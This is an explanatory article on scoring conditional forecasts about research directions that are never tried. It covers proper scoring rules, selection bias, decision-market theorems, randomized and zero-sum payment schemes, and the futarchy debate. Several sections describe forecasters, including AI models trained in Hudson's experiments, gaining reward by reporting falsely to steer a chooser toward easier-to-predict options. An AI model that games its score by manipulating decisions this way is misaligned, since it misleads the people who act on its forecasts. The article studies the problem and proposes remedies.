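# Conditional Forecasts About Research Directions That Are Never Tried

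## Why forecasts about untried methods go unscored

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if someone carries out a given option. Researchers make such forecasts whenever they plan, usually without writing them down. For example, a team might think that one training method will probably work if they give it six months and that another probably will not. Only the method the team tries produces a result to compare with the forecast.

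Suppose a lab has the resources to pursue only one of three methods, A, B or C. A forecaster puts the chance of success at 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. The lab pursues A, and A works. A common grade for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure; lower is better. The forecaster's score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The probabilities for B and C don't affect this score, which would still have been 0.16 if the forecaster had given B 0.05 and C 0.59, or any other numbers that left the lab pursuing A.

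Each option with a forecast is a branch. The chooser is the person, committee or program that picks a branch, and the decision rule is how the chooser turns forecasts into a pick, for instance "take the option with the highest forecast". A forecast is void when its branch never happens. The forecasting site Metaculus also voids such forecasts. In an example from its *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, forecasters give Alphabet's market value a 56% chance of declining if the search engine Bing reaches a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it does not. If Bing falls short, only the 44% forecast is scored.

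Conditional forecasts have an advantage over plain ones when the forecast itself affects what people do. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of an epidemic. A forecast of many infections prompts a government to impose social distancing, which keeps infections low and makes the forecast wrong. A forecaster who gives one number for "distancing" and another for "no distancing" can be right about both, but only one of the two can be checked against what happens.

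### Scoring rules and what they assume

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score has this property. If a forecaster believes that a method will work with probability q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For method A that is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a forecaster approaches certainty about something false. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the literature uses both signs, so a program that maximises the "negative Brier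 score" is minimising the penalty above. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier penalty of 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for no skill.

Calibration is a looser standard. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give probability q happen with frequency q, so that six in ten of the methods they rate 0.6 work. But calibration can be measured only on methods that are pursued. A forecaster who rates every pursued method 0.6 and every rejected one 0.3 will look perfectly calibrated if six in ten of the pursued methods work, even if seven in ten of the rejected ones would have worked.

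The guarantee of honesty assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks can influence the event. Boeken and colleagues trace this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. A forecast that informs a choice violates it, so they distinguish two kinds of correctness for conditional forecasts. A forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every branch that has some chance of happening once the forecast is out, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the branches that have none. If the lab always picks the option with the highest forecast, the accuracy of the 0.5 for B and the 0.3 for C affects only counterfactual correctness.

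### Success when chosen and success if assigned

"The chance that method B works" can mean two things. The success rate when chosen is how often B works in the cases where the chooser picked it. The success rate if assigned is how often B would work if someone picked it by lot. With M for the method pursued and Y = 1 for success, the two are

P(Y = 1 | M = B) and P(Y = 1 | do(M = B)).

The "do" comes from the theory of causal models. It means that someone sets M to B from outside, whatever the chooser would have preferred.

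A method's success rate among labs that choose it can differ widely from its success rate if labs were assigned it. Suppose 100 labs consider method B, and each runs a small pilot. The pilot goes well in 20 labs, and B would succeed in 16 of them. It goes badly in the other 80, and B would succeed in 16 of those. If labs pursue B only after a good pilot, it succeeds in 16 of the 20 labs that choose it, a rate of 0.8. If all 100 labs were assigned B, it would succeed in 32 of them, a rate of 0.32.

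Now take a forecaster who cannot see the pilots. Scored only on the labs that pursue B, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16, and a forecast of 0.32 has one of 0.39. The proper scoring rule does its job and rewards 0.8. A funder who reads that 0.8 as a reason to put all hundred labs on method B will see it fail in about two thirds of them. The two rates coincide when the choice depends on nothing that bears on success beyond what the forecaster already knows. (Much of the dispute over futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to make collective decisions by conditional prediction markets, concerns which of the two rates a market price measures.)

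### Three separate problems

Discussions of unscored branches often run together three difficulties with different causes.

One problem is that the forecaster can steer the lab's choice through the report. Suppose the lab in the opening example pursues the method with the highest forecast, and the forecaster believes the chances of success are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. If the forecaster reports honestly, the lab pursues A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and an honest 0.3 for C, the lab pursues C and the expected penalty falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The forecaster gains by sending the lab to the method least likely to work, and the two false forecasts go unscored because A and B are not tried.

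*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes the same incentive in decision markets, which are sets of conditional prediction markets whose prices guide a choice. Suppose a manager will hire one of two developers, and the market puts their chances of finishing on time at 60% and 80%. An expert who believes the chances are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the first price, and only if the manager hires the first developer. The expert therefore has an incentive to understate the second developer's chances, even with no private stake in who gets the job. This incentive disappears if the forecasts can't affect the choice, as when a lab settles on a method without looking at them.

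Selection bias, the error that arises when observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones, is harder to remove. The choice of a branch carries information about that branch, as the good pilots did for method B. In his slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson distinguishes "decision selection bias" from "incentives to bias", using the example of a board that may dismiss a chief executive. If traders expect the board to act on information they lack, the share price conditional on dismissal reflects the circumstances in which the board would dismiss, and the decision that prices favor may contradict what the traders themselves know. This can happen even when every trader is honest and none has any influence over the decision, because the cause is the chooser's private knowledge.

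The remaining difficulty is that people who learn by comparing forecasts with results are corrected only about methods that were tried. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a small example from the training of AI systems: when a program routes a message to one unit of an organisation, the result shows whether that unit was right, but not which other unit would have been. This problem does not require a dishonest forecaster or a well-informed chooser. If a lab pursues A every year out of habit, nobody has a reason to lie and the choice reveals nothing about either method, but a mistaken belief about B will last as long as the habit does.

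### Why research is a hard case

Election and sales forecasts are easier to score than forecasts about untried methods. An election takes place on a known date whatever anyone predicted. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) observe in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that a company choosing which of two product lines to produce can't score forecasts for the line it rejects. But the company has only two lines to compare, and it soon has sales figures for the one it chose.

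Research directions are numerous, and each can take months to try. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers on language processing, and the models proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. Other AI agents could attempt all 415 because each had to fit into 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Attempting every proposal is not feasible for full-size projects. Kanke notes that an automated research system called EviGraph runs pilots and then carries out only the best-supported hypotheses in full, so its expectations about the others are never tested at full scale.

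Skill at forecasting can leave more forecasts unscored. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of experimental judgment, points out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result need not run it and can save the computing budget for uncertain ones. This is sensible when the researcher's confidence is justified, but a researcher who is confident and wrong will skip the experiment that would have exposed the mistake.

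Even when a lab tries a method, the result may not settle the forecast, because the lab can run the method badly or compare it with a badly run alternative. This is well documented for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals, tuning each carefully. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best rivals were 1.4 times as fast at 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Rankings could also flip during a single training run.

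The forecast "this optimizer will prove at least 1.2 times as fast as AdamW" could be true on a small model and false on a larger one, and at either size it could come true because AdamW was poorly tuned. Careful testing does not remove all disagreement. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon, which was one of the strongest in tests by Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update.

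The error can also make a good idea look bad. Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation*, an article on social programs, warns that a randomized trial may find work release for prisoners ineffective when the fault lay in how the agency ran the program.

A forecast's score also depends on the threshold the forecaster chooses. In Kanke's study, four sets of proposals for one paper included a test of the same hypothesis, that a model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of equal size. Three of the tests required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. Anyone scoring the forecasts would have recorded three successes and one failure, even though three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis.

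A forecaster can remove some of this ambiguity by specifying the model size, comparison method, tuning effort and threshold in the question. This narrows the question, so a failure counts against only one version of method B, and the other versions remain untried.

### Models trained on resolved questions

The gap has started to matter for AI because developers now train language models on forecasts that they score once the outcomes are known. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes several such systems and notes that resolved events supply labels automatically. In *AlphaBet* (2026), the reward is the negative Brier score on resolved forecasting questions.

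In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions drawn from news, using the logarithmic score. On 293 separate Metaculus questions, all of which had answers, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell by about half. The researchers assumed that each event would resolve by a set date and that the model would not affect the outcome, and they discarded examples they could not resolve with high confidence. The forecasts looked days to several weeks ahead.

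These conditions hold for court rulings and elections, but they fail if the same model ranks research directions and a lab follows the ranking. The ranking then determines which forecasts resolve, and forecasts about the rejected directions would drop out of the training data, much as unclear questions do now.

People still make most of these choices. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment of four leading AI companies by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets. But researchers have begun to test models on the task. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked eight language models to choose between the next step that a paper's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. They presented each of 80 pairs in both orders. The models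 chose the recommended step in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, depending on the model, and the alternative in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2%. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the recommended step as the correct answer. A consistent preference for the alternative could reflect poor judgment or better judgment than that of the paper's authors, and the test has no results from the two directions to show which.

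In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan train models to predict which of two published ideas performs better on a benchmark. Both ideas in each comparison have known results, but the training data contain only ideas that somebody had already chosen to pursue and publish.

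## Theorems on rewarding honest forecasts when only one option is carried out

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, were the first to formally analyse a chooser who asks an expert about every option and then takes the one with the highest forecast. Under this rule, a forecaster can gain by steering the lab toward a method that is unlikely to work.

Suppose a lab will pursue method A or method B, and pays its expert 1 minus the Brier score for the method it pursues. The expert believes that A has a 0.6 chance of working and B a 0.1 chance. If the expert reports both numbers honestly, the lab pursues A and the expected reward is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the expert instead reports 0.05 for A and still reports 0.1 for B, the lab pursues B and the expected reward is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The expert earns more by steering the lab to the method that is more likely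 to fail, because its outcome is easier to predict.

An honest forecast for a method with chance q of success earns an average score of 1 − q(1 − q). This score is lowest at q = 0.5 and rises toward 1 as q approaches 0 or 1, so the expert gains by steering the choice to B whenever B is closer to certain failure than A is to certain success. If A has a 0.6 chance of success, this holds for any B with a chance below 0.4. A lab with one promising but uncertain direction and several nearly hopeless ones is therefore highly vulnerable to such steering.

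Changing the scoring formula does not help much. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats Othman and Sandholm's example with the logarithmic score, in which two options have success chances of 50% and 25%. The expert expects a higher score by reporting 20% for the first option, so that the chooser picks the second. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the chooser takes the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can always lead a single expert to reveal the best option and forecast it honestly.

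A decision market can reward a trader for steering the chooser to an option the trader knows is worse. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a market where the current forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar energy and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. Correcting the solar forecast alone would earn the trader nothing, because the company would choose wind. If the trader corrects the solar forecast and also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the trader expects to gain 2/9 on the quadratic score, a version of the Brier score.

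### Why every option needs some chance

A decision rule has full support if it gives every option a nonzero chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make an honest forecast the uniquely best report only if its decision rule has full support.

To prove this, suppose that after some final set of forecasts, the rule gives method B no chance of being tried. Take two experts who agree about everything except B, which one rates at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. The lab will never observe B's outcome, so it doesn't affect either expert's expected reward, and any given report is worth the same to both. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other. Honest experts would report different numbers, so honesty cannot be the uniquely best choice for each.

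The word "uniquely" matters because a lab that pays a flat fee gives nobody a reason to lie, but also gives nobody a reason to be accurate. There is also a narrow exception for a lab with a single expert, whose report determines the choice. The lab's rule may then give some options no chance after certain reports, but Chen and colleagues show that every such report has another arbitrarily close to it after which every option has a chance. They doubt that the exception is useful in practice.

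### Dividing the payoff by the probability of the choice

Full support is necessary, but drawing lots alone does not remove the incentive to steer the choice. Suppose the lab in the opening example pursues the method with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other method 10% of the time. An honest expert expects a score of 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.91, or about 0.78. An expert who falsely reports 0.05 for A expects about 0.86, because the lab usually pursues B and rarely tests the forecast for A.

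The remedy is to divide each payoff by the probability with which the lab chose that method. Let r(a) be the probability that the lab pursues method a, and let s(a) be the score the expert expects on a if the lab does so. The expert's expected reward is the sum over all methods of

r(a) × s(a)/r(a) = s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert expects the same total score as if the lab tried every method and scored every forecast. The expert therefore gains nothing by steering the lab toward one method. In the example, an honest expert now scores 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 on average, while an expert who tells the lie about A scores 0.46 + 0.91 = 1.37.

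Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are likelier to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance and weighting its mark by the inverse of that chance. (A learner can apply the same weights to observed outcomes, which is a separate use of the idea.)

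The cancellation holds only on average. Suppose a lab has three methods with success chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and pursues one of them, chosen with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. It multiplies the expert's payoff by 20 if it pursues either of the two less likely methods. An honest expert then receives between 0.71 and 0.93 nine times in ten, and between 10.2 and 18.2 the rest of the time. Choosing at random also lowers the lab's own chance of success from 0.60, which it would have if it always pursued the best method, to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.58.

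The lab can reduce this loss by making the lower-ranked methods rarer, but the multiplier then grows:

| Probability of each lower-ranked method | Lab's chance of success | Multiplier on their payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.596 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.5996 | 1,000 |

In their earlier paper on decision markets, Chen and colleagues prove that the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero. They also show how to choose probabilities that fit a budget. For each option, the organiser divides the most it might owe before scaling by the budget to get the smallest probability it can afford to give that option. Any remaining probability goes to the preferred option.

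If a lab might owe $1,000 on each of three methods and has $20,000, it must give each method a probability of at least 0.05. The remaining 0.85 goes to the favorite, which gives the 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 above. With 20 methods, the minimum probabilities add up to 1, so the lab must choose uniformly at random. With 21, they exceed 1, so no decision rule fits the budget. On the same terms, a lab would need $415,000 just to choose uniformly among the 415 small experiments in Kanke's study.

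Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, proposes insurance that moves the organiser's risk to a third party. This helps with the size of the payments, but the lab must still carry out methods it considers worse. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible". Hudson adds that the scaling requires people to know the exact probabilities they assign to their options, and they may not know them.

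Choosing research projects at random is easier when the projects are small. A lab that runs hundreds of small experiments a year can give one in twenty of them to ideas it ranks low and lose little on each. If a lab instead commits two years and most of its computing budget to a single direction, it would have to accept a random draw that chose a direction other than the one it preferred. If experts expect the lab to ignore an unwelcome draw, they will again treat the rejected methods as having no chance of being tried.

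The theorem also covers only a forecaster who wants the best expected score on the current report. Someone who trades several times may still profit by misleading other traders early and correcting them later. Even honest reports do not automatically combine well. Chen and colleagues note that if evidence about each option is independent of the others, results on ordinary prediction markets carry over, and the market can aggregate all the traders' information. They leave open the case where the evidence is not independent. Research directions often fall into that case, since a result about one training method tends to be evidence about related methods.

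### Paying one expert for a recommendation

A lab that does not want to choose at random can ask a single expert to recommend a method and forecast only that method's result. Paying the expert by the Brier score works poorly, because the expert will recommend whichever method is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that every payment rule that makes an honest recommendation the expert's best choice amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the lab's project.

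In a simple version, a lab offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the recommended method works. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An expert who recommends A and believes it has a 0.6 chance of working will buy until the price reaches 60 cents. The 60 shares cost $18.30 and pay $36 on average, for an expected profit of $17.70. If the expert instead recommended B, which they give a 0.1 chance, they would buy ten shares and expect a profit of 45 cents. The expert therefore wants the lab to pursue the method they think is better, and the number of shares they buy shows how likely they think it is to work.

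The price schedule must be the same whichever method the expert recommends. The lab can then always follow the recommendation, but it learns little else. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, the payment can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. (They also allow the expert to predict evidence that the chooser holds privately.) An incentive to be right about anything else would distort the recommendation.

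This restriction matters only when success comes in degrees, because if the outcome is simply success or failure, the probability of success determines the expected value. Suppose one direction will certainly cut training costs by 10%, while another has a one-in-five chance of cutting them by 50% and otherwise does nothing. Both have an expected saving of 10%. A lab might badly want to know which kind of direction it is funding, but if savings are all it values, it cannot reward the expert for telling it without also rewarding the expert for favoring the predictable direction.

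When the scheme includes several experts, no expert may profit if the project fails. This rules out short selling, which lets traders in ordinary markets profit from knowing that a popular direction is hopeless. The restriction applies when the other experts' information leaves open any belief about which action is best. It can lapse in special cases, such as when one expert sometimes knows the best action for certain and the chooser always follows that advice. A second expert then has no influence over the choice, so the chooser can pay that expert by the Brier score.

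Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that the chooser cannot generally pay experts in proportion to how much their reports change the chooser's beliefs. An expert whose information turns out to be worthless may still expect a positive reward. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing payments on how much the information was worth before anyone knew its content.

Giving the expert a share in the project suits research where the lab can measure what it wants, such as the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance. Hudson points out that specifying such a measure is often hard, and that the forecast probabilities may themselves be useful. A share gives the expert a reason to compare methods carefully, but the lab receives no forecasts for the methods the expert does not recommend.

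### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps the forecasts for every method and lets the lab choose without randomizing, but requires at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is their score on the pursued method minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. The lab pursues the method that received the highest forecast from any one forecaster.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that A has a 0.6 chance of succeeding and B a 0.1 chance. If both report honestly, the lab pursues A and each earns zero. If one reports 0.05 for A, the lab still pursues A because the other reports 0.6, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose by (0.05 − 0.6)², or about 0.30. If one reports 0.9 for B, the lab pursues B and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose by 0.64.

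The forecasters might instead both report 0.05 for A. The lab would then pursue B, but neither forecaster would gain from B being easy to predict, because their scores would rise equally and cancel. Either could do better by honestly reporting 0.6 for A. The lab would then return to A, and the honest forecaster would outscore the other by 0.30.

Hudson proves that this works in general. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own, the lab pursues the best option and everyone forecasts that option honestly. Any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes alike, all options alike and all forecasters alike must be zero-sum.

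The competition constrains forecasts for rejected methods less tightly. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of success and B a 0.5 chance, and one forecaster reports 0.05 for B. The other can report 0.61 for B, which makes the lab pursue it. Their squared errors are then 0.20 and 0.01, so the second forecaster wins by about 0.19. Because either forecaster could do this, reports for B stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a third method with a true chance of 0.3, the same reasoning allows any report from 0 to 0.6. The competition therefore constrains forecasts for close rivals to the favorite, but barely affects those for methods far below it.

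Hudson's theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. That is a lot to assume in research, where people disagree about a direction largely because they have seen different evidence. The strategy that punishes a liar also works against an honest rival who knows less. Suppose two forecasters both put A's chance of success at 0.6, but one knows from a private pilot study that B's is 0.5, while the other believes it is 0.2. If both report honestly, each scores zero. If the better-informed forecaster instead reports 0.61 for B, they can expect to score about 0.08, and the lab tries a method with a 0.5 chance of success instead of one with 0.6.

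When beliefs differ, a lab that takes the highest forecast will also tend to pick the method that somebody has overestimated most, even if everyone is honest. Averaging the forecasts reduces this problem, and Hudson proves that averaging preserves the incentives with two forecasters, again assuming that both know the truth. Another rule is to always pursue a method on which forecasts differ, if there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for every method in theory, but any small error creates a disagreement, so in practice the lab would be choosing among methods regardless of their merits.

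A lab willing to randomise a little can get more from competing forecasters than from a single one. Hudson shows that, with competition, the lab can randomise only among options it would accept if it knew the truth, and still make honest forecasts strictly best for each of them. It therefore never has to risk a direction it considers disastrous or absurd. The lab doesn't check the forecasts for the directions it excludes, but it does learn that those directions are poor enough to exclude.

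Competition also works well with many options. The lab can divide its list in half, ask which half contains the best option, and repeat with that half. Ten rounds are enough for about a thousand directions. However, the proof makes the same assumption of shared knowledge, and a forecaster would have to judge the best option in a group of hundreds.

Hudson is interested in AI systems that people use as forecasters. A model trained only on past events has had no chance to steer anyone, but it might start once its forecasts influence decisions. To test the zero-sum reward, Hudson built a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and trained models so that they could benefit from influencing the choice of action. Models with an ordinary accuracy objective became very accurate about whichever action the chooser took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first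 and then fell sharply, and the chooser's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum objective, accuracy across all actions and the chooser's results both kept improving.

One version of Hudson's method trains two identical copies of a model against each other, and another makes the copies differ by randomly switching off parts of the network. In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Training differing copies against each other removed the steering faster and more fully than training in a setting where forecasts had no influence. The competitors were versions of the same model, so this is weak evidence about forecasters with different information.

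### Forecasting a pilot study

A lab can avoid the problem by scoring experts on something it will observe whichever method it pursues. Wang and Pfeiffer call this proxy forecasting. In their main version, the chooser has a private signal about one of the options, and the experts forecast that signal. Once all the forecasts are in, the chooser pays the experts by a proper scoring rule and then takes the option that looks best. The experts' pay does not depend on the decision, so they have no reason to steer it.

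In research the signal could be a pilot study. Suppose a pilot goes well two times in three if the full method would work, and one time in three if it would not. (Wang and Pfeiffer use these rates in their simulations.) An expert who gives a method a chance q of working should forecast a good pilot with probability

(2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) = (1 + q)/3.

Success chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 become pilot forecasts of 0.53, 0.50 and 0.43. The lab can reverse the formula to recover what the experts believe about the full method.

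Noise in the pilot makes scoring experts on it less attractive. A gap of 0.3 in the chance of success shrinks to 0.1 in the pilot, so a small mistake in the forecast triples when the lab converts it back. The reward for accuracy shrinks even more. An expert who confuses a 0.3 method with a 0.6 method loses 0.09 in expected Brier score if the lab scores a full trial, but only 0.01 if it scores the pilot. Experts still do best by being honest, but they have much less reason to study the question.

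Wang and Pfeiffer describe two alternatives for a chooser with no signal of its own. It can give one expert a share of the project's returns in exchange for that expert's signal, and have the other experts forecast that signal. Or it can ask two experts for their signals and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty based on earlier tasks to discourage agreement that ignores the evidence. The second method doesn't need a project outcome, which helps when a direction takes years. Both fail if the experts who supply the signal collude with those who forecast it.

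The only version tested was the one with a private signal, in simulations with two options and three learning agents. After about 5 million steps, the chooser did as well as a statistical benchmark with access to everyone's signals. Given an option's true quality, the agents' signals were independent draws from a fixed distribution, and every agent faced the same task repeatedly. The signals of researchers who read the same papers would not be independent in this way, and few research choices recur millions of times.

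A pilot fits research better than the other proxies, provided the lab decides which pilots to run without looking at the forecasts. If it pilots only the directions with the best forecasts, the forecasts about the other pilots are void and the original problem returns on a smaller scale. A lottery over pilots would be much cheaper than one over full projects.

The harder problem is that the pilot may measure the wrong thing. The optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested beat AdamW by much more on small models than on large ones. If an expert knows that a method will disappoint in a small pilot but succeed at full scale, their honest forecast for the pilot will be low, and the lab will mistake it for a low opinion of the method. The lab needs to know how pilot results relate to full-scale results for each kind of method, and it can't learn this from methods it never takes past the pilot.

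### Keeping experts unsure of the choice

The full-support theorem concerns markets in which forecasters can see earlier reports. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) avoids it by having everyone report at once. A lender asks members of a community which borrowers are likely to repay, then follows a fixed rule with no lottery. But each recommender is unsure what the others will say, so cannot rule out that the lender will make a given loan and check the forecast.

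When the lender can fund every borrower who passes a threshold, York and colleagues pay recommenders only for loans that the lender makes. They adjust the score so that a recommender expects to earn zero if their belief is exactly at the tipping point, where a slightly higher report would secure the loan. A more optimistic recommender expects to gain if the loan is made, and a more pessimistic one has nothing to gain by securing it. Honesty is strictly best if there is always some chance that the other recommenders' reports will secure the loan even when this recommender reports zero.

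The method can reward dishonest reports when the lender can make only one loan, a case that resembles a lab choosing a single direction. York and colleagues give an example in which the lender averages reports from three recommenders. Their honest ratings are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 for one borrower, and 0.4, 0.85 and 0.4 for another. If all three report honestly, the first borrower gets the loan, with an average of 0.57 against 0.55, and the second recommender expects a payment of 0.07. If the second recommender instead reports zero for the first borrower, the loan goes to the other borrower and the recommender's expected payment rises to 0.17.

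For this case they use a different payment, based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each recommender receives a fixed amount if the chosen borrower repays, and pays a charge equal to the value the others lose if that recommender's report changes the decision. With equal weights of one third, and leaving aside the lender's minimum threshold, an honest middle recommender earns 0.4/3 = 0.133 on average and pays no charge. The lie would bring in 0.85/3 = 0.283, but it would move the loan away from the borrower the other two prefer. The charge for that is (1.3 − 0.8)/3 = 0.167, which leaves 0.117.

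York and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best under this payment if there are at least three recommenders, none has too much weight, and the others might hold any beliefs. This result has a small exception unless there is a minimum threshold, because without one a recommender can raise or lower every forecast by the same amount without changing the ranking.

A research funder could copy much of this, without funding anything at random, by collecting sealed forecasts from reviewers before they meet. Unlike Hudson's forecasters, the reviewers could have different information from one another. The funder would need to keep them from learning each other's views, which is difficult in a small field where people have argued about the same directions for years.

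The incentive to forecast honestly is also stronger for some directions than for others, because a reviewer's forecast affects their pay only if the other reviewers' reports make it matter. This is quite likely for two directions that divide the field. But when nearly everyone dismisses a direction, a reviewer will expect the funder to reject it whatever they report, so they can misstate its chances with almost no expected loss of pay.

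## The futarchy dispute over what a conditional price measures

Under futarchy, Hanson's proposal, a public body chooses a goal, such as raising a measure of national welfare, and traders bet on that measure in a separate market for each option. The body adopts the option with the best price, and bets on the other options are refunded. Because of the refunds, if a contract that pays $1 if method A works trades at 80 cents, that price is a forecast that A has an 80% chance of working if someone pursues it. The same scheme could choose projects. Open Philanthropy (2014) describes an aid organization that opens a market on how much each proposed project would reduce deaths, then looks for the projects with the largest predicted effect.

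Critics object that such a price mixes the effect of an option with whatever the choice of that option reveals.

### A lab with a private pilot

Suppose a lab is choosing between methods A and B. It first runs a small pilot of A, which has a 0.3 chance of going well. A works with probability 0.8 after a good pilot and 0.2 after a bad one, while B works with probability 0.5 either way. The lab pursues A if the pilot goes well and B otherwise. Traders know all these figures but not the pilot's result.

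Anyone who buys a contract on A gets their money back if the pilot goes badly, so the contract is worth 80 cents. A contract on B is worth 50 cents. Both prices are correct conditional forecasts. But if someone assigned A by lot, it would work with probability

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

A second lab that has run no pilot and chooses the direction with the higher price will pursue A, and have a 0.38 chance of success instead of the 0.5 chance it would have with B. It would make the same mistake for any B with a chance of success between 0.38 and 0.80.

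The lab that ran the pilot does well by following its own rule, which gives it a 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 chance of success. But it can still misuse the price. If it takes 0.8 as the market's estimate of A's chance of success and then raises that figure because its pilot went well, it counts the pilot result twice.

### How the objection developed

Hanson himself raised the problem under the name "decision selection bias". He says in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he discussed it in a 1999 talk and two 2006 papers. In his slides on conditional markets, he relates it to Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about acts that are good evidence of a reward but do not cause it.

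Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* returns to the example of the board that may dismiss its chief executive. Hanson says he designed it as a worst case, in which the board knows exactly what the company would be worth either way. To argue that the problem is rare, he draws other patterns of uncertainty, many of which produce little bias. But the drawings can't show how often choosers know more than traders, and a lab runs pilots to learn more before it chooses.

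The bias can arise even if no one is keeping a secret. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes a hypothetical market on whether North Korea would attack the United States with a nuclear weapon if Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush won the presidency. There are seven equally likely states of the world. Clinton wins in three of them and Bush in four, and an attack happens in one state under each winner. The market therefore puts the chance of an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush does. But the winner doesn't affect whether an attack happens in any of the seven states, so the chance would be 2/7 if someone imposed either candidate.

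The gap arises because Kim Jong-un's survival in power is a confounder, a common cause of the election result and the risk of attack. When a reader questioned the timeline, Anders_H explained that the problem occurs if the confounder becomes known after traders set the price but before the choice is made. Hanson blames the same order of events.

Abram Demski made a similar point in 2017, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight brought it to a wider audience. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) compares conditional prices to observational statistics, which show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. One of its examples builds on the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion to use markets to decide which appeals from banned commenters to read. Suppose an assistant, playing the same part as the private pilot, already screens the appeals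 and passes on only those with at least an 80% chance of success. A trader can then expect to profit by buying any contract under 80 cents, because the market will void the bet unless the appeal is strong. Every price therefore rises to at least 80 cents, even for a hopeless appeal.

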